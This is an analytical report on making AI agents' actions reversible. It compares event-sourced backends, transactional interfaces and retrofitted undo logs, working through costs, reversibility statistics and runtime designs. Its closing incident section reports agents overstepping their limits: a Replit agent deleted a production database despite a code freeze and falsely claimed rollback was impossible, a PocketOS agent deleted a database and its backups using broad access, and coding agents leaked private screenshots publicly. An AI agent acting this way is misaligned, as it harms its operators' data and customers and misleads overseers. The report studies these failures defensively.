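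Surveys of this kind also leave out most developers, since only 37% of respondents to JetBrains' *Microservices* (2022) said they developed microservices. *Insights on Microservice Architecture Through the Eyes of Industry Practitioners* (2024) asked how teams manage data that several services share. Only one participant mentioned event sourcing, but because the question was open, others may not have thought to mention it.

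By 2023 the news site InfoQ had placed event sourcing in the "late majority" phase, which would mean that most of its likely users had already adopted it. Dudycz (2023) calls that too optimistic in *Recap of Event Sourcing Live 2023*. He runs workshops and consults on event sourcing, so he has no obvious reason to understate its popularity, and he admits to being "part of the bubble". Interest in agents has not produced a visible rush towards specialised products either. KurrentDB, formerly EventStoreDB, leads DB-Engines' *Ranking > Event Stores* (2026), but its popularity score was 1.02 in June 2026, slightly lower than a year earlier.

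On this evidence, only a minority of microservices use event sourcing, and it is probably even less common in older business software. The data would fit a share of either 2% or 20%. In both cases, most of the software the wholesaler's agent uses is probably CRUD.

### Logs that serve other purposes

Counting every system that keeps a log makes the share look much larger. The systems below resemble event-sourced backends but offer different kinds of undo.

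| System | What it keeps | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Git | A snapshot of the files at each commit | Changes to committed files |
| Accounting ledger | Every posting, with corrections as new postings | Wrong balances, but not changes to the customer records beside them |
| Database write-ahead log | Low-level changes, usually until recovery no longer needs them | Everything after a chosen moment, if the company also has a backup and an archive of the log |
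| Message stream between services | Messages about changes, often for a limited time | A change whose old value is still in the stream |

A coding agent usually works on files that developers already keep in Git, so the rarity of event sourcing hardly affects it. The wholesaler's agent edits customer records, which the accounting ledger doesn't contain. Restoring those records from a snapshot or the database's write-ahead log would also undo everyone's later changes.

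Research on agents has the same gap. The survey *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and found more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on governing it or recovering from errors. It describes its collection as a scoped map, not a complete census. It also counts publications, many of them about agents' own memories, so it provides little evidence of how many companies could reverse a change to a customer record.

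### Who adopts event sourcing, and why

*An Empirical Characterization of Event Sourced Systems and Their Schema Evolution* provides the fullest evidence on event sourcing in practice. It is based on 22 interviews with 25 engineers, who had worked on at least 35 event-sourced systems, and covers 19 of those systems in detail. These 19 range from an identity system with 50,000 events to an inventory system with 1.1 billion. The engineers had a combined 103 years of experience with event sourcing, but 16 of them had three years or less.

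| Reason | Systems, of 19 | What the engineers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | 12 | Several read copies of the same data, or easier scaling |
| Audit | 9 | Evidence for regulators, answers for customers, explanations of changes |
| Complexity | 4 | Software designed around business processes |
| Trend | 3 | A chance to try the pattern |

The list doesn't include undoing mistakes. The audit reasons come closest, but they concern explaining a change rather than reversing it. These companies therefore justified their investment in event sourcing by other benefits. A firm that wanted safer agents but had no use for the audit trail or the flexibility would have to justify the same investment by undo alone.

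All 19 systems benefited from event sourcing, according to the study, and none went back to storing only current state. But the study can't show how often adoption fails, because its sample contains only adopters. The researchers recruited volunteers through online groups for event sourcing and a related design method, and asked each one to suggest others. Teams that had given up on event sourcing would have had little reason to be in those groups. Two of the four researchers worked at a software company, AFAS, and had long experience of building a large event-sourced system. Even in this sample, most engineers said they wouldn't use event sourcing in every system, because of the complexity it adds.

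### The five difficulties engineers reported

The engineers found event sourcing hard to learn. More than half said thinking in events was very different from thinking in current state. Developers also had to get used to reading from copies that lag behind the log, and one engineer called this "the biggest hurdle".

Changes to the form of events, or schema evolution, caused more lasting trouble. Suppose the wholesaler's events contain credit limits without a currency, and the wholesaler starts selling abroad. Its new software needs a currency for every limit, including those in old events. The engineers had used five techniques to handle such changes. The choice of technique matters for undo because some of them change the history.

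| Technique | How it works | Engineers who used it | Effect on a later undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned events | Add a new event type and keep the code for the old one | 2 | History stays intact |
| Weak schema | Write code that tolerates missing or extra fields | 11 | History stays intact |
| Upcasting | Translate old events each time the program reads them | 12 | History stays intact but loads more slowly |
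| In-place transformation | Rewrite the stored events | 5 | An error can destroy old values |
| Copy and transform | Write translated events to a new stream | 14 | History stays intact if the old stream is kept |

The study recommends starting with versioned events and weak schemas, then using upcasting, and copying only when performance or maintenance suffers. It reserves in-place transformation for systems that need neither immutability nor an audit log, so that technique is unsuitable for a company that wants event sourcing for undo.

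Several engineers also complained of immature tools, though the study appeared in 2021 and products may have improved since. Ten said rebuilding read copies was slow. One scheduled rebuilds for weekends because that cost less than having developers speed them up, and another moved old events to a separate stream to leave fewer to process. Correcting customer 117's record wouldn't require a rebuild, but fixing a bug in the code that produces a read copy often would.

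The last difficulty is privacy law, which can require a company to delete personal data that an event log was designed to keep. Two of the systems removed or anonymised the data, which meant rewriting events. Another kept personal details in a separate store and combined them with the events when it read them. It showed default values in place of deleted details.

### Converting software that already exists

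There is little evidence on conversion. *An Empirical Characterization of Event Sourced Systems and Their Schema Evolution* gives the number of events and event types for many of the systems, but its tables don't list how many people built each one or how long it took. One engineer in the paper always starts a new system without event sourcing and converts it once the team trusts its understanding of the business. Another warned that event sourcing adds risk while that understanding is still changing. By this advice, the wholesaler should convert its stable software first, even if agents cause more trouble in the newer parts.

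Two studies of event-driven architecture, in which programs communicate by publishing events, give indirect evidence. Such programs often store only their current state, so the findings may not fully apply to event sourcing. *On the Migration of Legacy Systems to an Event Driven Architecture* (2025) surveyed 31 professionals about moving old systems to that architecture. The respondents relied mainly on business processes and human expertise to guide the move and made little use of automated tools. Deciding what the events should be is therefore likely to take time from people outside the IT department. One engineer in the interview study similarly said business analysts told his team what the events should be.

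*Uncovering the Hidden Potential of Event-Driven Architecture* (Lazzari, 2023) compares the finished code of two versions of the same application, one built with events and the other with REST, a common style of direct requests between programs. After building both, developers added a feature to each version in five successive rounds. The event-driven version separated different concerns better but did worse on coupling, cohesion, complexity and size. A comparison based on one application isn't conclusive, but the result is consistent with the interviewed engineers' complaint about complexity.

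The hardest part of a conversion may be finding every program that writes to the old database. At the wholesaler, these programs could include the customer screens, a nightly import from the web shop and a spreadsheet macro that someone in finance wrote years ago. Any program left out would either stop working or change data without recording an event. A retrofit leaves these programs unchanged.

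### The costs item by item

Both approaches take design work, storage and testing, but they place the effort differently.

| Cost | Event-sourced backend | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An event for each kind of business change | An inverse, or a hold for approval, for each write operation |
| Existing data | Import the records and switch every program that writes | Nothing to move |
| Screens and reports | Build read copies and handle their delay | Stay as they are |
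| Storage | All events, plus the read copies | Copies of changed records, for a chosen period |
| Erasure requests | Keep personal data apart, or rewrite events | Find and delete the saved copies |
| Training | Developers learn a new way to design software | Developers learn to use the wrapper |
| Tests | Old events still load, and corrections work | Each inverse works, including after someone else's edit |
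| Outside changes | Few, because the company owns the software | Repairs when a vendor changes its API |

Storage is unlikely to decide the choice. The inventory system's 1.1 billion events took up 250 gigabytes, or about 227 bytes each. At that size, a company with a million writes a month would add 2.7 gigabytes of events a year. A wrapper that saved a 5-kilobyte record before and after each write would add 10 gigabytes a month, or about 30 gigabytes in total if the company deleted the copies after 90 days. Both amounts are small for a business database.

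Retention matters more for privacy. Suppose customer 204 is a sole trader who asks the wholesaler to erase his personal data. With a wrapper, the wholesaler has to delete his before-images as well as his current record, and his name may appear in saved copies of other customers' notes. A 90-day limit would eventually remove any copy the wholesaler missed. The wholesaler can't simply put the same limit on an event log, because current records depend on old events. Under either approach, the undo program also needs a list of erased customers, or it might restore data that the wholesaler had to delete.

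### A worked example

Suppose a firm's agents use 20 tools, each with ten write operations. The firm controls five of the tools and vendors run the other 15, so the firm controls 50 write operations and vendors control 150. The firm could retrofit logs to all 20 tools, convert its own five to event sourcing and retrofit logs to the rest, or convert its own five and bar agents from the rest.

Every figure for days of work below is an assumption, chosen to show how the costs add up. None is a measurement.

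| Work, in person-days | Retrofit all 20 | Convert 5, retrofit 15 | Convert 5, bar agents from 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events and corrections for own tools, 4 days per operation | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Inverses or holds for own tools, 1 day per operation | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverses or holds for vendor tools, 2 days per operation | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Moving data and switching other writers, 40 days per converted tool | 0 | 200 | 200 |
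| Read copies, 20 days per converted tool | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Erasure and retention, 10 days per converted tool, 3 per retrofitted one | 60 | 95 | 50 |
| Training 8 developers, 10 days each | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Undo screen and record of agent runs, 40 days | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total to set up | 450 | 1,015 | 670 |
| Upkeep per year | 94 | 124 | 40 |
| Total after five years | 920 | 1,635 | 870 |
| Write operations covered | 200 | 200 | 50 |

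The upkeep figures assume that a fifth of the operations change each year and that updating one takes as long as writing it did. They also include two days a month for testing the vendor tools' inverses. A "covered" operation has either an undo or a hold for approval, so the last row doesn't mean that all 200 operations become reversible.

Barring agents from vendor tools takes the fewest days of work over five years, but the firm's staff would then have to do the work in those tools themselves. If this took one day a week, it would add about 250 days over five years. The option would then take more days than retrofitting everything and still cover only a quarter of the operations.

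The first two options differ by 565 days of set-up, all of it for the firm's own five tools. Both options retrofit the vendor tools, so the time spent on those doesn't affect the difference. If each vendor operation took five days to set up, both totals would rise by 450 days. The extra set-up would give the firm a complete business history of its five tools. Versioned tables would record most of the same old values with far less set-up, so the firm would need a use for the history besides undo to justify the extra time.

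The 40 days per tool for moving data and switching writers is probably the least reliable assumption. Ten days might be enough for a tool with one database and one program writing to it. If this work took 200 days per tool, converting the five tools and retrofitting the rest would take 1,815 days instead of 1,015. New tools have no old data to move, so event sourcing adds 73 days per tool instead of 113, and would add fewer if the developers already knew the pattern. Event sourcing is therefore much easier to justify for software that the firm was about to build or replace anyway.

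### Who pays

When a firm converts its own tools to event sourcing, most of the cost falls on its IT budget. Other departments spend time on it too, because analysts have to help define the events and staff have to get used to screens that may not show their changes right away. The firm also gets the benefits, so it can at least weigh them against the money and time it spends.

With vendor software, the vendor would pay to build undo, but its customers would benefit. On the figures above, each customer spends 20 days writing and testing inverses for the same ten operations. If 500 customers do this, they spend 10,000 days on work that the vendor could do once. The vendor could also do it better, because it can see its own stored data and can update the inverses along with the API. But it has little reason to start unless it can charge for the feature or fears losing customers. A large buyer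 could make undo a condition of its contract, and smaller customers would benefit if the vendor then offered it to everyone.

### What model-written code may change

Language models can already write some of this code, as CoAgent's ToolSmith did for Kubernetes. Suppose they halve the time for events, inverses and read copies, but not for moving data, privacy work or training. In the example, setting up the retrofit for all 20 tools would then take 275 days instead of 450. Converting five tools and retrofitting the rest would take 715 days instead of 1,015. The difference would shrink from 565 days to 440, but the option with conversion would take 2.6 times as many days as the full retrofit, up from 2.3, because code makes up a larger share of the retrofit's setup time.

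Models may also help with upkeep. If a vendor renames a field, a model could draft the repair within minutes of a failed test. Someone still has to supply a test that would catch a bad inverse, and many model-written undos failed in EvoUndo, which suggests that this checking will remain a large part of the work.

Models would do more to close the gap if they could also find every program that writes to an old database and move the data safely. Delegating this is riskier than delegating a single inverse, because a mistake in the move could put wrong values into the history that every later undo relies on, while a bad inverse affects one operation.

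## What fraction of agent actions could either approach make reversible?

The cost example's count included operations with either an undo or a hold for approval, so it is a poor measure of how many actions an undo could reverse. Two 2026 measurements of reversibility appear to conflict. Anthropic found that under 1% of agents' tool calls appear irreversible, while Waghmare and Sufi rated more than half of the tools that change anything as irreversible.

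### Anthropic's count of calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified 0.8% of the calls as apparently irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

Claude could use the instructions and conversation around each call but couldn't inspect the system behind the tool. The request that set customer 117's limit to 50,000 looks reversible, even if the database no longer holds the old limit. Claude may therefore have counted many overwrites as reversible when nobody could have recovered the old value.

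Anthropic also had no reliable way to link separate requests into runs, and some problems appear only when calls are combined. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Someone who saw only the flight booking would have no reason to think it needed reversing.

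Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so agents that edit files hundreds of times count for more than agents that finish a job in five steps. Many of those files are in Git, where an edit is easy to reverse. If no coding call was irreversible, about 1.6% of the other calls would be.

Some of the actions in the sample may never have happened. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades Claude orders are carried out, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. A simulated email could count as irreversible even though nobody received it.

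For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the calls themselves, though they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. Small errors matter because the outcome is so rare. If Claude had wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless calls, half of the 8,000 flagged calls would be false alarms. The sample also comes from a single provider and covers only late 2025 and early 2026.

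### Waghmare and Sufi's registry of tools

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. The tools were on 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | Run a read-only query | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded prior state | Make a Git commit | 31 (5.8%) |
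| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and knowable cost | Create a database table | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Close a browser tab | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the result or compensate for it | Run a query that writes to a database | 115 (21.5%) |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration. R3 also includes changes to access, passwords, availability and physical objects. Of the 203 tools outside R0, 115 (57%) are in R4.

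Waghmare and Sufi produced these draft ratings with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. For 139 of those, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so the review isn't an independent check.

| Draft class | Tools rated in review | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
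| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

Only half of the ratings matched, and 67 of the 73 changed ratings moved towards harder recovery. Almost no R1 ratings remained. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an incidental notification doesn't affect the class of the change that triggered it, but a reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure would choose R4.

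The review covered every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools, so its 51% match rate doesn't apply to the whole registry. If the reviewed tools are typical of their classes, about 74% of all 536 ratings would match.

### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the difference comes from counting calls in one case and tools in the other. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 400 calls to a tool that reads customer records and one call to a tool that sends email. Half of its tools are irreversible, but only one of its 401 calls is.

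Anthropic's total also includes calls that only read data. We can roughly estimate how common these are from Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 1,209 recorded runs from two benchmarks, which simulate tasks such as banking, office work and customer service. A simple rule for spotting writes would have paused 1,895 of the 8,761 calls, or 22%. If 22% of the calls in Anthropic's sample also changed something, 3.7% of those changes would be irreversible.

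That is still far below 57%. If reads alone explained the gap, only 1.4% of the calls in Anthropic's sample could have changed anything, which is hard to believe when so many of the calls came from agents that write software.

The definitions differ too. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put intended messages to outsiders in R4, and Anthropic uses such a message as its example of an irreversible action. So the wholesaler's price offer is irreversible under two of these definitions and compensable under the first.

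A tool can also be rated by the worst thing it could do. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, call a tool destructive if any possible call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A tool that can run any database command counts as destructive, even if the agent only uses it to read data. Waghmare and Sufi also start from a tool's broadest effect, but their rules lower the class for some narrower requests. Anthropic's figure instead covers the calls that agents made.

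Worst-case counts are hard to get right. Yao and colleagues' automatic search flagged 1,995 of 16,711 tools (12%) as possibly destructive. But when they listed all the tools in 40 code repositories, they found that the search had missed 83% of the destructive ones, so 12% is not a reliable estimate of the true share. Two language models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of the cases they coded. Human annotators felt sure about 56 tools and agreed with the models' final label for 51 of them. In the other five cases, the models had labeled as destructive an action that the annotators considered reversible or harmless.

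### From single calls to whole runs

A rate of 0.8% per call sounds low, but agents make many calls. If every call has the same independent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action in a run of n calls is:

`P(n) = 1 − (1 − 0.008)^n`

| Calls in the run | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 500 | 98% |

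A run of 200 calls would contain 1.6 irreversible actions on average.

Calls are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of all runs are coding work with no irreversible actions, and 1.6% of calls in the other half are irreversible. A 200-call run outside coding would then have a 96% chance of at least one irreversible action, but the chance across all runs of that length would be 48%. But an agent that finishes every job by emailing a customer takes an irreversible action in every run, however short. Anthropic's sample doesn't show which pattern is more common, because it contains individual calls rather than whole runs.

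Most irreversible actions are ones the user wanted. If one in 100 irreversible actions were a mistake, a run of 200 calls would have about a 1.6% chance of including such a mistake. A company that runs such an agent 50 times a day would then have one about every working day or two. The one-in-100 rate is an assumption, and none of these studies measures it.

### The reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* offers a measure for a whole task. It sorts actions into idempotent ones, which change nothing in the outside world, reversible ones, which have an exact inverse, compensable ones and irreversible ones. The reversibility ratio of a task T is:

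`ρ(T) = idempotent and reversible tools / all tools available for T`

If R0 and R1 stand in for the idempotent and reversible classes, the ratio for Waghmare and Sufi's whole registry is 364 out of 536, or 0.68. Scaling up the results of their review lowers it to about 0.53.

The paper concludes from this that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that cause an unavoidable loss if the user changes the instructions. For the draft registry, that would be 64 actions in a run of 200. This calculation assumes that a share of tools equals the same share of calls, which is true only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The wholesaler's agent has one reading tool and one email tool, so its ratio is 0.5, but 400 of its 401 calls need no undo.

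The ratio can still help compare sets of tools before an agent starts work. In the paper's experiments, agents used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange travel or publish a report, and the user changed the instructions partway through. The recovery method went back to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the change, compensated for actions where necessary, and continued from there. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

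| Reversibility ratio | Average score with recovery | Average score when the agent knew the change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.83 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 3.52 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.36 |

Most of the drop came as soon as some tools lacked an exact inverse. Lowering the ratio from 0.50 to 0.25 made almost no further difference. When a user changes their mind, it seems to matter more whether the agent has already taken even one conflicting action without an inverse than how many of its tools lack one.

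### What better backends could change

Of the 203 tools that change something, 88 (43%) are in R1 to R3. The 31 in R1 are already restorable if their ratings are right, so any improvement would have to come from the 57 (28%) in R2 and R3.

Some of those 57 need very little to become reversible. Waghmare and Sufi put creating a database table in R2 because dropping the table can leave an empty internal table behind. Their R3 category includes a Git command that clears the list of changes ready to commit. Adding the files again may pick up newer versions than the ones on the list, but saving a copy of the list beforehand would solve that.

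For other actions, better records would solve only part of the problem. If an agent removes a colleague's access to the order system, a log can show which permissions to restore, but she has still lost an afternoon's work. A cancelled booking may still carry a fee. So either approach could gain at most 28% in R2 and R3, and probably less.

Scaling up Sufi's review to the whole registry changes the starting point. About 258 tools would then change something, instead of 203.

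| Class | Draft share of tools that change something | Share after scaling up the review |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 15% | 2% |
| R2 or R3 | 28% | 34% |
| R4 | 57% | 65% |

The adjusted shares are rough because three reviewed tools that moved from R0 to R4 represent 29 tools in this calculation. Still, the shares suggest that doubts about the ratings affect R1 most, and that roughly 30% of the tools that change something are in R2 or R3 with or without the adjustment.

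### Is R4 really out of reach?

The estimate so far assumes that neither approach can help with any of the 115 tools in R4. But R4 includes both disclosures to outsiders and irrecoverable destruction. In POLAR, Kang and colleagues give similar effects separate labels, one for actions that irreversibly use something up and one for external side effects, although they score both 0.

A better record can't undo a disclosure such as the wholesaler's price offer, but saved state can reverse some destruction inside a company's own system. In Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, saved values reversed the row changes made by a tool they rate R4, unless someone had since edited the same row. That rating describes the tool without a saved copy. *Parallax* claims that no action within a system's own domain is truly irreversible if the system saves enough state beforehand. That is too strong, because the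 saved state may be incomplete or the agent may delete it.

To see how many R4 tools are like this one, we would need to sort them by effect. The labels that tools carry under the Model Context Protocol allow a partial attempt. A developer can declare that a tool only reads, that it is destructive, or that it is "open-world", meaning that it deals with things outside its own system. Unless the developer declares otherwise, the protocol treats a tool as open-world. Waghmare and Sufi found labels they could compare for 98 of the 115 R4 tools:

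| Label | R4 tools | R1 to R3 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world | 73 (74%) | 59 (74%) |
| Closed-world | 15 (15%) | 19 (24%) |
| Read-only | 10 (10%) | 2 (3%) |
| Total with labels | 98 | 80 |

The open-world label is as common among tools that Waghmare and Sufi consider recoverable as it is among R4 tools (74%), so we can't conclude from it that three quarters of R4 tools have external effects. The label can apply both to a tool that deletes a customer from a vendor's application and to one that emails the customer, even though the vendor could keep a copy of the deleted record and nobody can recall the email.

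The 15 closed-world tools are the most likely to involve internal destruction. If a better backend could help with all of them and the 57 tools in R2 and R3, it would cover 72 of the 203 tools, or 35%. If half of all R4 tools destroyed data but disclosed none, the figure would be about 56%. That half is a guess that can't be checked using the labels.

For calls, the most useful estimate combines Anthropic's 0.8% with the 22% share of writes from the benchmark runs. Out of 1,000 calls, 784 would only read, 208 would make changes that look reversible, and eight would look irreversible. If most of the eight are messages or payments, neither event sourcing nor a retrofit would reverse them. A better backend could make sure that the other 208 are as reversible as they look. It could therefore help with at most about a fifth of all calls, and the true share is lower because Git already protects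 much of what coding agents change. This estimate is rough because the two samples come from different kinds of work.

### How much of the gain needs event sourcing

Going by the classes alone, very little reversibility depends on event sourcing. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a tool that meets the other two conditions moves into R1 with either a complete before-image or an event log. No tool in the registry needs event sourcing to change class.

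Event sourcing would still make an undo more dependable, because its history doesn't rely on a wrapper and includes changes made by later writers. Versioned tables have the same advantages.

Saved copies also have limits that the registry doesn't show. In their replay of recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi simulated a system that copies a private file before an agent adds text to it. Only 15 of 59 such additions met the conditions for a recoverable private change. The simulated system reversed all 15 exactly, but 14 of them were in runs with planted malicious instructions. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, saved copies would have reduced approval requests from 1,904 to 1,903. The simulation didn't cover copies of database records, which would matter more for the wholesaler.

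In these figures, before-images could move nearly all the tools that can be moved to a better class. The extra benefit of event sourcing would be fewer failed undos, which a count of tools can't measure.

### Why a count of actions doesn't measure harm

Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much harm it does, since a reversible action may do serious damage before anyone reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi say their classes don't replace a judgement of severity. Anthropic had Claude score risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Agents that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records averaged 4.4, even though looking up a record doesn't change it, while agents that automatically sent meeting reminders, which nobody can unsend, averaged only 1.7.

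Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a year. In 990 cases it enters a wrong value, which costs $2 of staff time each to correct, and in the other ten it emails a wrong price, which costs $5,000 each to honour. An undo that removed the whole cost of the 990 wrong values would handle 99% of the mistakes but prevent only $1,980 of the $51,980 in losses, or about 4%.

The result reverses if the worst mistakes happen inside the database. Suppose the ten expensive mistakes were deleted customer accounts that cost $5,000 each to rebuild by hand. A saved copy of each account would prevent most of the loss, while an undo for the 990 small errors would save little. To decide where to add undo, the wholesaler would have to estimate how often the agent gets each operation wrong and what the mistake costs with and without an undo.

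Even an accurate figure for the share of reversible calls doesn't reflect how much damage each call can do. A single call deleted PocketOS's production database, and it would have made up only 0.5% of a run of 200 calls.

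## Should agents be confined to event-sourced or transactional backends?

A strict requirement would let agents read from any system but write only to backends that store every change as an event or hold changes until someone commits them. The wholesaler's agent could still look up customers, but it couldn't edit customer 117 until the wholesaler had replaced its CRUD database or put a transactional interface in front of it.

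### The case for a requirement

The main argument for confining agents to event-sourced backends is that the log records every change, because a change can reach the current state only through the log. A retrofitted log records only what someone thought to save in advance.

That argument assumes that nobody can shorten the log. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) tested a common protection, in which each record includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. In each of 2,000 trials, a program deleted one record at random. The fingerprints alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions. They missed those at the end of the log, where an agent's latest mistake would be, because no later record refers to the missing one. Periodically certifying the newest fingerprint exposed all 2,000. A requirement would have to cover this kind of protection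 as well as the storage design.

A rule about backends also doesn't depend on the agent choosing a safe route. Abdelwahab points out that Railway already offered safer routes when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. The agent used neither the changes staged for review nor the tool server with short-lived access tokens. Nobody had asked it to delete a database, but it treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue and can make the damage worse.

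A shared requirement would also give buyers more leverage over vendors. A vendor can move fast, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to the API within days of the incident. But Railway added only a delay, and a buyer who insisted on event sourcing would have demanded far more than PocketOS needed.

### Objections and replies

Only a minority of systems seem to be event-sourced, and the wholesaler can't convert a vendor's application at all, so few backends would qualify if the rule required event sourcing. The rule also accepts transactions, which most SQL databases support. But the wholesaler's ordinary database could commit within seconds, satisfy the rule and still have no trace of the 5,000 limit at 10:30. To prevent this, the rule would need a minimum period in which the backend can reverse a change. A CRUD database with versioned tables could meet that condition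 too, so the architecture would no longer determine which backends qualify.

A requirement might also leave agents able to do much less. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *L3M*. L3M is a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's requests. It lets agents act without review only through "tame" tools, whose effects it can undo or whose reach a person has limited in advance. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent solved 27.0% of the tasks at least once with tame tools alone, and 41.7% with an unreviewed shell, which runs commands the agent chooses. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does, but the share is closer to half if successful attempts are counted instead (18 against 34).

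Firms could reduce that loss by granting exceptions, and a rule with exceptions that a named person has to sign is better than no rule. But firms would probably want exceptions for email, payments and the customer database at an outside vendor, and agents can do much of the serious harm through those tools.

No backend can undo external effects such as the price offer once the email is sent. A transactional interface would hold the email until someone commits it, which would prevent mistakes that a reviewer spots in time, but a drafts folder can do the same without a change of backend.

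Finally, a rule about architecture may not ensure that a firm can recover what it needs. The wholesaler wants the old limit back without losing the new address. An event-sourced system that records only "customer updated" events would pass an inspection but still make that recovery slow and error-prone. The best argument for the rule is that an inspector can check a design before anything goes wrong. But a firm can also test recovery in advance by making deliberate mistakes in a test copy and counting how many it manages to reverse.

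### Requiring an undo without prescribing the storage

Tallam's architecture applies the requirement to each action instead of to the backend. One component, the reasoning plane, decides whether an agent may act. Four others carry out the decision in the network, the identity system, the machine the agent runs on and the data. Every instruction with a side effect must come with a second instruction that compensates for it, and permission for the first includes permission for the second. Policy writers classify actions as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and an agent needs explicit authorisation for any non-compensable action.

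Under this design, permission to set customer 117's limit would include permission to set it back. The compensating instruction would still need the old value, and Tallam relies on the surrounding systems to make compensation possible. Tallam says the gap between the specification and current runtimes is "largest here", and concedes that authorising non-compensable actions moves the problem to policy instead of solving it. Tallam's tests cover the decision-making core with a simulated agent and simulated enforcement, so they don't show that the design can roll back real records.

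L3M checks claims about undo before the agent starts. Each kind of effect, such as writing a file or fetching a web page, has a declared limit on how far the runtime can reverse it. A tool gets the weakest limit among the effects it uses:

`undo limit(tool) = weakest undo limit among the tool's effects`

A tool that edits a file and also sends a web request therefore counts as irreversible, and so would one that saved a draft and emailed the wholesaler's customers. Developers may declare a tool less reversible than the limit allows, but L3M won't start if any tool's declaration exceeds the limit.

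The check is only as good as the declared limits, which people write. For file edits, Eisenach and colleagues support the limit with a mathematical proof that the inverse restores the earlier contents. The proof covers a model of the edit, and they treat showing that the live system matches the model as a separate task. L3M keeps the agent's own history in an append-only log but undoes file edits with before-images, so even this strict check doesn't require event-sourced files. "Tame" actions also aren't always reversible. A Git push counts as tame once a person has named the permitted destinations, even though L3M can't undo it.

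### Three incidents

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying it out, had told it to freeze the code. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one, and Replit's checkpoints restored the data. An event-sourced backend could also have recovered any changes made since the last checkpoint, provided the agent had no permission to delete the log. A transactional interface could have held the deletion so that Lemkin could reject it before it took effect.

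The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 came closer to a permanent loss. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single API call removed the database and the backups on the same volume. The newest other backup was three months old. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's access token covered the customer's whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. He also says Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, but does not say whether the recovery used them.

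Another customer lost a volume through the same API on 13 April. A Railway employee confirmed in a thread on the company's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were permanent.

Event sourcing alone would not have saved PocketOS's data, because a log on the deleted volume would have been lost in the same call. The agent's request bypassed Railway's staged changes, which were already a form of transactional interface, and it would also have bypassed a wrapper around the agent's approved tools. PocketOS needed either a copy that the agent's token couldn't reach or a deletion delay that the host enforced on every route.

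No log could have reversed a disclosure that came to light in September 2026. *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* (Tom's Hardware) describes how coding agents published private images while preparing code changes for review. Reviewers needed to see the images, but GitHub's command-line tool can't attach them in private repositories, so the agents uploaded them to public repositories and linked to them. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that the images exposed customer records and unreleased features. The figures come from Glow, a security company with a commercial interest in such findings.

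Git keeps every committed version, so these agents were already using something close to an event log, which made the leak harder to clean up. Deleting a screenshot in a new commit leaves it in the history, and one agent in Glow's report had tied its images to a specific commit. Even rewriting the history wouldn't remove copies that other people had made. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under a developer's own username, where an employer's rule about its backends might not apply.

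| Incident | Event-sourced backend | Transactional interface | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | All data, if the agent can't delete the log | All data, if someone rejects the deletion before commit | Data up to the last checkpoint, as happened |
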